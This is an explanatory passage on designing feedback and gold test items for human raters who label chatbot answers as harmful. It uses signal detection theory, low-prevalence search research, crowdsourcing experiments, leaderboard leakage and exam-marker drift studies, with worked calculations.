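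With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rarer. The published regression implies that the average criterion rose from about 0 to 0.55 among novices and from about 0 to 0.27 among professionals. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Feedback did not improve d' in either group.

Professionals may have shifted their criterion less because they brought expectations from their jobs. Among participants who started without feedback, professionals were already somewhat strict, with a criterion of 0.37, while novices started at 0.04.

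The carry-over among novices was large. Twelve of them did the feedback run first, which ended with 240 cells, few of them blasts. When they then began the run without feedback, half the cells were blasts again, but their average criterion was 0.89, and they showed no sign of relaxing it over the next 120 cells. At the novices' average d' of about 0.8, someone with a criterion of 0.89 would catch roughly 31% of blasts, compared with 64% at a criterion of 0.04.

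The same thing could happen to the company's raters. They might learn from weeks of feedback that harmful answers are rare, and users might then discover a trick that makes the chatbot produce many more. If feedback has stopped by then, the raters may miss most of the new ones.

### Less bias, but no better discrimination

Like these experiments, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) gives little reason to expect feedback to improve raters' perception. It reports two experiments with 518 people in total, about half of whom learned after every trial whether they were right. Even after seven days of training, feedback had not improved their ability to tell the stimuli apart or to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Feedback did reduce their bias towards one answer and improve the calibration of their confidence.

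The better calibration is more encouraging for outcome feedback than Benson and Önkal's study of football forecasts, where showing people the outcomes did very little. The results may differ because people in a perceptual experiment see many more outcomes, each right after they make a judgment.

These are simple perceptual tasks, in which there may be little left to learn about what the targets look like. In labeling, revealed answers can still raise d' by teaching raters a rule they didn't know, such as the one about drug doses. Once raters know the rules, further right-or-wrong messages will probably change mainly the criterion.

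Feedback reduced bias in Haddara and Rahnev's experiments and produced it in the others. Both results make sense if feedback pushes people towards the criterion that gives the fewest errors. That criterion is 0 when targets and other items are equally common, and much higher when targets are rare.

### The most accurate rater finds almost nothing

The error-minimising criterion follows from the signal detection model in the first section, where impressions from harmless answers centre on 0 and those from harmful answers on d'. An impression of strength x is exp(d'x − d'²/2) times as likely to come from any one harmful answer as from any one harmless answer. If a share p of all answers is harmful, there are (1 − p)/p harmless answers for each harmful one. To make the fewest errors, a rater should say "harmful" only when the first number is larger than the second. Setting them equal, solving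 for x and subtracting d'/2 gives

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

Suppose only 500 of the company's 10,000 answers are harmful, instead of a quarter, and a rater with a d' of 1.5 judges them all. Then (1 − p)/p is 19, its logarithm is 2.94, and the best criterion for accuracy is 1.96. With that criterion, the rater finds about 56 of the 500 harmful answers and is right 95.2% of the time, compared with 95% for a rater who marks everything harmless without reading it.

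With a criterion of 0, the same rater finds about 387 harmful answers but also flags about 2,150 harmless ones, and accuracy falls to 77%.

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)/(pR)] / d'

| One miss is as bad as | Best criterion | Harmful answers found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
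| 1 false alarm | 1.96 | 56 | 32 | 95% |
| 10 false alarms | 0.43 | 313 | 1,130 | 87% |
| 19 false alarms | 0 | 387 | 2,150 | 77% |
| 50 false alarms | −0.65 | 459 | 4,350 | 56% |

The organisers have to choose a row. If a false alarm takes two minutes of an expert's time and a missed answer could help someone make a poison, 50 may be too low. But a company that scores its raters on percentage correct has chosen the first row, probably without meaning to.

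Real raters move only part of the way to the values in the first row. When a fifth of the blood cells were blasts, the most accurate criterion would have been about 2.3 for novices and 0.86 for professionals. Novices reached 0.55 and professionals reached 0.27, roughly a quarter to a third of the way.

Even a shift of a third of the way would put the company's rater at a criterion of about 0.65. The rater would then miss 230 of the 500 harmful answers instead of 113, while false alarms would fall to about 770 and accuracy would rise from 77% to 90%. The organisers would see the higher accuracy and think the rater had responded well to feedback. Truthful feedback about accuracy can therefore train raters to miss rare harms.

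How far raters would shift in a real campaign is uncertain. The fractions come from fewer than 50 people, who each saw a few hundred cells. Weeks of feedback could shift raters further, but Wolfe mentions earlier studies in which truthful feedback during an experiment hardly moved the criterion.

Feedback in practice is often worse than in these experiments because it covers only some of the errors. Wolfe's example is airport screeners, who learn of some false alarms because someone opens the bag on the spot, but probably never hear about a weapon they let through. Similarly, if experts in a labeling campaign review only the answers that raters flag, the raters hear about every false alarm and none of their misses. Han and Dobbins (2008) deliberately created a similar situation by telling people that their misses were correct, which made them stricter.

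### Changing the score or the feedback

The simplest correction is to report a score that weights each error by how serious the organisers consider it. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, a rater could lose 19 points for each miss and one for each false alarm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes a similar "Airport" scheme by Navalpakkam and colleagues, in which people lost more points for missing a target than for a false alarm, and gained more for finding a target than for correctly rejecting an item. The scheme was highly effective at reducing the prevalence effect.

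Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes* that rewards can bias perceptual decisions just as prevalence can, so the scores have to be right. A penalty of 50 points for a miss would make sensible raters flag nearly half of the harmless answers.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports an experiment in which people searched mammograms and received false feedback about cancers they had missed. They missed fewer cancers afterwards but raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Organisers should not give false feedback, because it is dishonest and raters who compare notes in online forums would soon stop believing any feedback.

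### Refresher blocks

An honest alternative is the **refresher block**, a short run of items with many targets and full feedback during ordinary work. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses in their 2007 experiments, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a later study of the same problem, reports that only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms.

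In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. The main task had 250 displays, 10% of them with a T, and no feedback. Halfway through, about half the students did a refresher block of 50 displays, half of which contained a T. After each response, the display stayed on the screen for three seconds with any T circled in red. The other students received 50 displays with feedback, all containing a T, scattered through the task.

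Both methods raised the share of rare targets that people found in the ordinary displays, and neither method was reliably better than the other. People also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

False alarms did not increase this time, but a large increase was unlikely in this task because few people mistake an L for a T once they look at it. The false alarm rate stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Most misses in this task probably happen because people never look at the target. But a rater who reads a whole chatbot answer and still can't decide whether it is harmful will raise false alarms under a more lenient criterion. If refresher blocks moved the company's rater from a criterion of 0.65 back to 0, the rater would find 117 more harmful answers and flag almost 1,400 more harmless ones, or 12 extra false alarms for each additional harmful answer found.

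In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, 160 people searched for two targets, T and O. When all the scattered extra displays contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A refresher block containing only dangerous drug advice may therefore not help raters spot answers that encourage self-harm.

In the other experiment, 81 people received the extra targets either with or without feedback. The targets helped even without feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from seeing targets more often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people missed about 30% of the extra targets, and missed targets can't change their expectations. The result also suggests that organisers who want to keep their answers secret could add harmful gold items to the ordinary work without giving feedback on them.

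The company should also weigh refreshers against other uses of the same money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test images into a breast screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The company already sends each answer to five raters, so one alternative to refreshers is sending doubtful answers to a sixth.

The supply of gold items is the tightest limit. One refresher block of 50 for every 250 ordinary answers, as in the experiment with Ts, would mean four blocks over a rater's 1,000 judgments. Those blocks would use all 100 of the company's harmful gold items, leaving none as hidden gold to check whether the refreshers were working. Two blocks would be more realistic.

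Organisers can also create fake targets, as astronomers do with simulated signals. Many countries require airports to use a system that projects images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted a fake. The company could have its experts write harmful answers as fake targets. These would have to resemble the harmful answers the chatbot produces, or raters would learn to find only the fakes.

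## Visible test questions in paid crowd work

Airport screeners are employees, so most stay in the job after failing a test. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, strangers do small tasks for a few cents each and can stop whenever they like. Organisers use visible test questions both to teach raters and to remove careless ones, which makes it hard to tell why the questions help.

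### Drawing boxes around faces

Hettiachchi and colleagues asked raters on Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The job had 140 photographs with 1 to 14 faces each, and paid about four cents per face. The raters came from a pool of more than 8,000 people already qualified for this kind of work, and each version of the job drew on a separate part of the pool.

The score for each face was the area shared by the rater's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. For example, two boxes of equal size that shared 80% of their area would score 67%. A missed face scored 0, and the overall result was the average over all the real faces. Drawing a box around something that wasn't a face did not lower the score, so a rater who became more willing to call a blur a face could score higher without getting better at telling faces from blurs.

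Without gold, raters averaged 73.7%, and they did worse on photographs with more faces. The experimenters tried several standard remedies: paying by the number of faces, offering a bonus afterwards, splitting photographs into smaller tasks, and having raters add to each other's work in turn. None improved on 73.7%, and the last lowered the score to 55.6%.

Visible gold was the only remedy that helped. Gold photographs looked like any others until the rater submitted the boxes. The rater then saw the correct boxes next to their own, a score for each one, and the number of missed faces and of boxes that matched no face. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared three schedules:

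- **Upfront:** a fixed number of gold photographs at the start and none later.
- **Regular:** one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones throughout, with an offset so that raters couldn't predict the next one.
- **Fibonacci:** gold at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and after the 50th photograph one for every 19 ordinary ones.

In all three, the experimenters warned raters that poor results on gold questions would exclude them from future tasks, but didn't block anyone. A variant of the regular schedule replaced the warning with a bonus for accurate work.

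The final version built on the Fibonacci schedule. A banner showed raters their running accuracy and performance tier, and higher tiers earned bonuses. A rater who failed a gold photograph immediately got another, and one who failed three in a row was blocked if their average was also too low.

| Version | Mean overlap (%) | Standard error | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold | 73.7 | 0.46 | 183 |
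| Upfront | 75.5 | 0.53 | 166 |
| Regular, with warning | 75.5 | 0.58 | 168 |
| Regular, with bonus | 74.7 | 0.59 | 194 |
| Fibonacci | 75.7 | 0.58 | 177 |
| Fibonacci with tiers, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 | 0.41 | 168 |

The three schedules with warnings all beat the version without gold by about 2 points, but they differ from one another by only 0.2, which could easily be due to chance. The consequences added 3.6 points, about twice what any schedule achieved alone. The uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors, because a few people usually do most of the work in a crowd job. Only 24 raters took part in the version without gold.

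As raters worked through more photographs, quality fell in the version without gold and in the upfront version, but held steady in the regular and Fibonacci versions. For a long campaign, this difference is a better reason to keep giving feedback than the averages are. But these were short jobs. The raters on each schedule gave 700 responses in total, five per photograph, while a single rater in the eight-week chatbot campaign makes 1,000 judgments.

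### Learning, fear and leaving

Raters may have improved because they learned rules such as how tightly to draw a box or how small a face still counts, or because they feared exclusion and worked harder. Results may also have improved because weak raters left. Many raters in the visible gold versions stopped after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute some of these departures to the checks and count them as a benefit.

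Average accuracy could rise by 2 points just because weak raters quit. Suppose 40 of the company's 50 raters are right on 85% of items and the other 10 are right on 60%, for an average of 80%. If five of the weaker raters quit after failing some gold items and the rest share the work equally, the average rises to about 82%.

The decline in the upfront version suggests that learning doesn't fully explain the results. Raters are unlikely to forget how to draw a box halfway through a job, and those without gold got worse too. Fading effort is a more likely explanation, and continuing checks may have kept effort up or led tired raters to leave. Raters may also have come to depend on the feedback, as the guidance hypothesis predicts.

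In the table, raters with warnings spent slightly less time on each photograph than raters without gold, which fits poorly with the idea that fear made people more careful. However, the times were measured from accepting a task to submitting it, so they include any breaks.

The final version is even harder to interpret because it introduced the banner, bonuses, blocking and extra gold at once. Most of its gain came on photographs with many faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that raters could see from the running score how much a few bad photographs could hurt them. But blocking is designed to remove weak raters, and bonuses did no better than warnings when the experimenters compared them directly.

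A company with raters on eight-week contracts could separate these causes better by randomly splitting the raters into four groups. The first would see correct answers without any penalty, the second would only be warned that poor scores could end their contracts, the third would get both the answers and the warning, and the fourth would get neither. The company would then compare the groups' scores on hidden gold, including the scores of raters who quit. With 12 or 13 raters in each group, this would detect only large effects, but a company that hires raters for several campaigns could combine the results.

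### The mix of labels among the test questions

Raters also learn from visible test questions which label to expect. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had raters judge whether products in an online shop matched a search. A phone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". The correct label was "Not Matching" for about 83% of the results in the test set.

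Raters first had to complete 20 training questions. They then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones and got an explanation after each mistake. The experimenters varied the share of gold items that were "Not Matching" from 8% to 84% across five groups.

The average accuracy of individual raters rose steadily from 69% to 79% as the mix of answers in the gold came closer to the mix in the test set. This is a weak reason to match the two mixes, because a rater who marked everything "Not Matching" would have scored 83%. The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose gold had the most even mix (47% "Not Matching" and 45% "Matching"), compared with 85% in the group whose gold matched the test set.

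A likely reason is that raters who had seen mostly "Not Matching" items shared a bias towards that label, much as people became stricter when melanomas were rare. This bias raises individual accuracy, but a majority vote doesn't remove it. Le and colleagues also describe careless raters who notice that one label dominates and deliberately choose it every time.

The evidence for the even mix is thin. The published percentages imply a test set of 600 results, so the majority vote's 2.7-point lead is a difference of 16 results. The groups may also have contained different kinds of raters. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 did the training and 116 passed. The pass rate was 93% with the even mix and 72% to 81% with the other mixes.

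Raters may also bring expectations from earlier jobs. In previous runs of the same task, about 80% of the items were "Matching", and partly for this reason Le and colleagues chose a test set weighted toward the other answers. An organiser who hires experienced raters could ask what mix of answers they are used to.

For the chatbot campaign, an even mix would use 50 harmful and 50 harmless gold items for teaching. Raters would probably call answers harmful more readily than they would with a quarter-harmful mix, which suits a company that worries more about missing harmful answers than about false alarms. The even mix would also use half of the company's 100 harmful gold items.

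### Training before work, during work and by example

Some organisers prefer to teach raters before the job starts. *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase, 2015) compared this with training raters during the job, whenever they gave a wrong answer to a question with a known answer. The experiment had 1,200 raters and four kinds of task, including spam detection and sentiment analysis. Trained raters did up to 5% better than untrained ones and took up to 41% less time.

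Those figures are the best cases. Part of the benefit came from eliminating malicious raters, so departures complicate this experiment too. Hettiachchi and colleagues also point out that in the version with training during the work, every question was a gold item. A real campaign can't do that, because it would collect no new labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often to give feedback.

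Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, found a cheaper method that worked better than visible gold. Raters searched the web to answer difficult questions, each of which took about eight minutes. One group first read an expert's solutions to two questions. A second group tried the same two questions and then saw the expert's solutions, which is how visible gold works. A third solved the two questions without seeing any solution, a fourth checked other raters' solutions, and a fifth had no training. Everyone then answered five new questions.

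| Training | Correct answers | Reached the new questions and answered at least one | Finished the job | Cost of training per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | 38% | $0.00 |
| Solving two questions | 54% | 25% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solving two questions, then seeing expert solutions | 51% | 26% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two solutions by other raters | 55% | 44% | 29% | $1.00 |

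Dropout probably doesn't explain why the expert examples worked, because about as many people stayed in that group as in the group with no training. With visible gold, only a quarter of the raters got as far as answering a new question. These raters were presumably among the most persistent, but they still did worse than those who had read examples, and their 3-point lead over raters with no training wasn't statistically reliable.

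Surprisingly, raters learned less from solving a question and then seeing the solution than from just reading the solution. Doroudi and colleagues found a possible explanation in the raters' mistakes. Many of the questions required several steps, and people often gave the answer to an earlier step as their final answer. Raters who had received visible gold made this mistake least often. They may have compared their answer with the expert's, noticed that error and ignored the rest of the solution.

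Accuracy on individual questions fits this explanation. On an easy question where stopping too early was one of the few possible mistakes, the visible gold group was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the group with no training. On a question with no tempting intermediate answer, the visible gold group was right 26% of the time, compared with 43%. Raters who had solved the practice questions may also have decided they were good enough and stopped checking their answers.

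In a second experiment, raters who checked one short and then one long solution by other raters did about as well as those who read expert examples. This could save expert time, but it may be riskier in labeling. Raters can learn a useful search strategy from a solution that reaches the wrong answer, but a confident explanation of why a poison recipe is harmless would teach them the wrong labeling rule.

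These were only two training questions in an unusually demanding task. Still, the company has a good reason to begin with worked examples that give the panel's verdict and reasoning. It can then use visible gold to correct individual raters' repeated mistakes. Asking raters to explain how the panel's reasoning differs from their own might also help. Doroudi and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it.

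### Wear on gold items

Revealing answers wears out gold items as tests, and the amount of wear is easy to estimate. Suppose W raters each see g gold items from a shared pool of G. On average, the campaign reveals each answer

R = W × g / G

times. If a rater is truly right on a share p of such items, the standard error of the rater's measured accuracy is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / g]

If 100 raters do 100 tasks each, with a pool of 200 gold items, the regular schedule gives each rater 20 gold items and the Fibonacci schedule gives 11. The table also shows what happens if the organisers exclude anyone who scores below 70%.

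| Schedule | Gold items per rater | Reveals per item | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Chance of excluding a rater who is right 80% of the time | Chance of keeping a rater who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 20 | 10 | 9 points | 9% | 25% |
| Fibonacci | 11 | 5.5 | 12 points | 16% | 30% |

The Fibonacci schedule almost halves the wear on the test questions, but it excludes nearly twice as many good raters. Neither schedule is precise enough to justify firing a rater over a single score.

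Multiplying the number of reveals by the square of the standard error gives

R × SE² = W × p(1 − p) / G

The number of gold items per rater cancels out, so a sparser schedule can't improve the trade-off between wear and precision. It lowers both. Improving the trade-off requires a larger pool or fewer raters for each item.

The Fibonacci schedule lets organisers notice a bad misunderstanding sooner, because a rater has seen five gold items by the tenth task, compared with two on the regular schedule. Later on, organisers would notice problems more slowly. In the eight-week campaign, a rater labels about 125 ordinary answers a week and would see only six or seven gold items a week, compared with about 31 on the regular schedule. Weekly accuracy would have a standard error of about 16 points instead of 7.

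Over the whole campaign, the regular schedule would show each rater 250 gold items and the Fibonacci schedule would show 58. If the company used all 400 of its gold items evenly, its 50 raters together would see each answer about 31 times on the regular schedule and 7 times on the Fibonacci schedule. The standard error of a rater's measured accuracy over the eight weeks would be 2.5 percentage points on the regular schedule and 5.3 on the Fibonacci schedule, which is probably still precise enough to judge the rater's overall accuracy.

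A rule of thumb from Liu and colleagues, cited by Hettiachchi and colleagues, sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who provides 100 labels would get 10 gold items, close to the Fibonacci schedule's 11, and one who provides 1,000 would get 32. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price, and it is meant to measure raters rather than teach them.

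Raters can learn to recognise gold items that a campaign reuses. If a rater recognises a share r of the gold and is right on a share p of the rest, the measured accuracy is r + (1 − r)p. A rater who is right 60% of the time but recognises 30% of the gold will score 72% and pass a 70% threshold. Larger samples don't correct this error, because it shifts the average.

### Making more gold and rationing it

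Organisers can enlarge the pool by generating gold items automatically, a method Oleson and colleagues (2011) called **programmatic gold**. They take items with known answers and introduce a specific kind of error, so they also know the answers to the new items. For example, they could replace the phone number in a correct business listing with a wrong one. If raters often overlook a certain error, the organisers can produce more items that contain it and explain the mistake to anyone who misses it. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite the method as a way to increase the amount of gold per question without raising costs.

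The company could take an answer about painkillers that the panel judged harmless and change the dose to a dangerous one. Raters who saw both versions might learn exactly what separates a harmless answer from a harmful one. But someone has to check that each edit changes the verdict, and edits that work for doses may not work for judgments such as whether an answer encourages self-harm. As with other fake targets, raters may also learn to find only the organisers' edits.

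Labeling platforms let organisers limit their use of gold in other ways. *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, from the platform company Appen, describes two uses of gold. In **quiz mode**, raters must pass a test made up entirely of gold items. In **work mode**, gold appears among the ordinary items at a frequency the organisers choose. Organisers often use a quiz followed by work mode, which combines the upfront and regular schedules.

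Organisers set a minimum accuracy for passing the quiz and staying in the job, and they can discard the work of raters who fall below it. They also write a reason for each correct answer, and raters see both. The "Hide Answer" setting turns visible gold into hidden gold. Appen recommends it for organisers who worry that raters are sharing test questions, but warns that raters won't learn from answers they can't see.

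The settings apply to individual items, so one campaign can use visible gold in the quiz and hidden gold in the work. Hiding the answers keeps the gold items in the work usable for longer, but it removes the ongoing feedback that accompanied steady quality in the face experiment. An organiser could compensate by telling raters that hidden checks continue. If feedback helped mainly by encouraging effort, this might preserve much of the benefit.

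By default, the supply of gold limits how much each rater can do. Suppose the company loads 100 gold items, reserves 20 for the quiz and puts one of the remaining 80 on each page with four ordinary answers. A rater will run out of gold after 320 ordinary answers, about a third of the planned 1,000. With nine ordinary answers on each page, the limit is 720. The organisers can let raters continue without further checks, but then they have no measurements from the last part of the campaign, when drift is most likely to have built up.

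The advantage of visible gold over hidden gold is that raters can object to it. Appen shows organisers how often raters miss each test question and how often they contest it as unfair or wrong. If the organisers correct or disable an item, the platform recalculates the scores, and raters who failed because of it can return. The company's ground truth is only a consensus of experts, so when many careful raters contest the same item, the panel should look at it again before sending anyone a warning.

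### When scores reveal the answers

Developers of machine learning systems have a similar problem. In a typical competition, the organisers withhold the correct labels for a test set, teams submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows each team's score. If teams can submit many times, the scores gradually reveal the labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can happen without any knowledge of the subject. A team submits k lists of random yes/no guesses. By luck, some lists score above 50%, and the team combines those by majority vote on each item. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

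With a test set of 200 items, 100 random lists of answers are enough to build a list that appears to be about 65% correct but would be right only half the time on new items. In general, this false advantage grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of random lists and n is the size of the test set.

The **Ladder** method limits the leak by reporting only clear improvements. The organisers choose a margin, say 5 percentage points. If a team's new score beats its best published score by more than the margin, they round the new score to the nearest 5 points and publish it. Otherwise, they publish the old score again. After publishing a score of 70%, they would report a 73% submission as 70% and a 76% submission as 75%.

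This works because scores can't rise forever. With a margin of 5 points, a team can see only about 20 improvements, however many lists it submits, and it learns very little from its other submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and a test set of size n, the error of the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For a test set of 200, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by about 14%, whereas √(k/n) increases tenfold.

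Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried it on 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition, which had little overfitting to begin with, and the rankings barely changed. They suggest that competitors who use the test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already behave much as the Ladder requires.

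The parallel with raters holds for performance feedback, such as the running accuracy in the face experiment's banner, but not for visible gold. Visible gold gives raters the answers directly, so hiding small changes in their scores wouldn't protect those answers. Raters are also supposed to learn from the gold they see. A rater who learns from a gold item why a certain dose is dangerous can use that knowledge on thousands of other answers, whereas a competitor gains nothing of value from learning the quirks of a test set.

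Raters also have less opportunity than competitors to work out answers from scores, because a rater usually answers each gold item once, while a competitor can repeatedly submit new guesses for the whole test set. A rule that publishes only improvements would be harmful in a long campaign, because a rater whose work was getting worse would keep seeing their best score. It would be better to update a rater's displayed score after a clear change in either direction.

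The biggest difference is that many raters share one pool of gold. Blum and Hardt's simplest design assumes that each team has a single account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up analysis, finds that when a participant has several accounts, the Ladder needs a test set whose size grows in proportion to M/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the acceptable error. Fifty raters who pooled what they learned would be like one participant with 50 accounts. For an error of 10 percentage points, M/ε³ is 50,000 for those fifty raters and 1,000 for a single rater. The formula leaves out constants and describes the worst case, so these aren't real requirements, but the guarantee still gives little assurance to a company with 400 gold items.

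Kaggle uses a simpler safeguard that the company could copy. It calculates public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another, and competitors see no scores from the second part until the competition ends. The company could teach with 100 gold items and keep the other 300 hidden, without reporting any scores on them during the campaign.

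## Markers of written examinations

Testing organisations already separate teaching markers from measuring them. Markers first learn from scripts (candidates' written answers) shown with their official scores. They then mark live scripts for days or weeks, mixed with some scripts whose official scores are hidden from them.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines the scoring of English tests taken by about 1.7 million schoolchildren in 11 US states and territories in spring 2017. For these tests, 1,329 markers gave short written answers a score of 0, 1 or 2. The markers first studied the scoring guide and examples of each score, then scored practice answers and received feedback. They had two attempts to qualify. To pass, they had to match the official score on at least seven answers out of ten, and no score could be two points off.

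During live marking, 5% of the answers were hidden gold, and 15% were scored independently by two markers. Team leaders used both checks to decide whose work to look at more closely, and gave those markers feedback.

A ten-answer test is a weak filter. Ignoring the rule about two-point errors, a marker who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of passing one attempt and a 62% chance of passing at least one of two. The live checks provide much more evidence, because each marker scored an average of 485 hidden answers. The organisers used each hidden answer about 43 times, which would have been risky if they had revealed the scores.

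Hidden gold can also limit how many wrong marks stand when a marker has a bad day. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, 2009) describes English on-screen marking in which every 20th script had an official mark. If a marker got one of these badly wrong, the team leader could review the last 20 scripts and ask the marker to redo them.

For *Online standardisation*, Morin, Holmes and Black surveyed 12,681 examiners in England about their training. Fewer than half said they could see clear reasons for the official marks on practice scripts. Examiners also tended to read the reasons only when their own mark was wrong, so someone who reached the right mark for the wrong reason might never find out. In a labeling campaign, a rater could correctly label a poison recipe harmful, but only because its tone is rude, and then label a polite one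 safe.

Morin and colleagues also cite evidence that team leaders underestimate markers' errors when they can see the marks they are checking. A team leader who reviews a rater's labels should therefore decide on a label before looking at the rater's.

### How markers' severity changes

To measure drift, researchers estimate each marker's **severity**, or reluctance to give a higher score, separately for each period. One common model is

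ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α_t − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the marker gives a score of k, so the left side is the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the candidate's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, α_t is the marker's severity in period t, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from k − 1 to k.

Suppose a candidate of ability 1.5 answers a question of difficulty 0.5, and the steps are −1 for going from 0 to 1 and +1 for going from 1 to 2. In week one, the marker's severity is 0. The log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 2, so a 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. By week four, the marker's severity has risen to 0.8, which lowers both log-odds by 0.8.

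| | Severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| Week four | 0.8 | 17% | 57% | 26% | 1.08 |

The same script has lost about a third of a point. A harmful-or-harmless label has only one step, so severity is nearly the same as the criterion. The drifting rater in the first section, whose criterion c rose from 0.22 to 0.70, became more severe by about 0.8 to 1.0 on this scale.

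The week-four scores would be the same if the marker hadn't changed and the candidates were weaker by 0.8. To tell a harsher marker from weaker candidates, the organisers need markers to share some scripts. Double marking can show that one marker has become harsher than another, but if all the markers become harsher together, the organisers can detect it only by re-marking scripts that were scored earlier.

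Measuring the drop for a single marker takes many scripts. If all the hidden scripts were like the one above, the marker would need to score about 31 of them in each week for the drop to be twice its standard error. If 5% of scripts are hidden gold, that means marking about 620 scripts a week, roughly five times as many as each of the company's raters judges.

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) improves estimates from limited data by assuming that a marker's severity in one period is usually close to that in the period before. In simulations with two markers per script, this reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. But when data are sparse and the analyst assumes from the outset that markers hardly drift, the estimates understate real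 changes. Assuming little drift would therefore be a poor choice for checking whether a round of feedback had caused a sudden jump in severity.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports no meaningful change over time in the markers' collective accuracy, although individuals varied from day to day. Differences between markers accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between answers accounted for 22%. So once markers have passed their training, it may be more useful to explain the kinds of answer that confuse everyone than to send each marker a personal report.

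The result is only limited evidence against drift. The study measured accuracy by the size of errors, regardless of direction, so markers who went from slightly too generous to slightly too harsh would have looked unchanged. The markers were also supervised throughout, with no unsupervised group for comparison.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* looks at drift from one round of testing to the next. Scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe, while essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on scales covering 432 to 582 points. Opposite drifts can cancel out in a total score, but a company that tracks the share of harmful answers relies on a single label, so it has no other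 drift to offset that label's drift.

### Rescoring old scripts

Markers can rescore old scripts to check for a shared drift. Donoghue and Sgammato show that testing whether the new scores are lower than the old ones can be badly misleading, because organisers often choose the old scripts by their score.

Suppose a company takes 100 answers that a rater labeled harmful in week one and 100 labeled harmless, and has raters label them all again in week eight. Assume that a quarter of all answers are harmful, that every rater catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. About 27 of the 100 answers first labeled harmful were false alarms, and raters will clear most of those the second time. They will also miss some of the truly harmful ones, so only about 61 of the 100 will be labeled harmful again. About 15 of the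 other 100 will be labeled harmful for the first time. The number of harmful labels therefore falls from 100 to about 76 even though no rater's standard has changed, and the drop would be highly significant in a standard paired test.

The solution is to measure how much the labels differ when there has been no time for drift. Donoghue and Sgammato do this with a second score from the original occasion. The company already has such scores because five raters label each answer.

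| Harmful labels the second time | Of 100 first labeled harmful | Of 100 first labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Second rater in week one | 61 | 15 |
| Week eight, no drift | 61 | 15 |
| Week eight, with the drift from the first section | 48 | 8 |

The company should compare the week-eight figures with the first row, separately for each column, and then combine the two results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method gave false alarms about 2% of the time. It almost always detected a shift as large as one standard deviation in the quality of the scripts, but it was much less sensitive to smaller shifts with only 50 scripts. The simple paired test was trustworthy only when the old scripts had the same mix of scores as the original marking.

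Rescoring doesn't use up gold items, because it doesn't require the correct answers. For the same reason, it can show that a standard has changed but not whether the original standard was correct.

### Testing feedback during live marking

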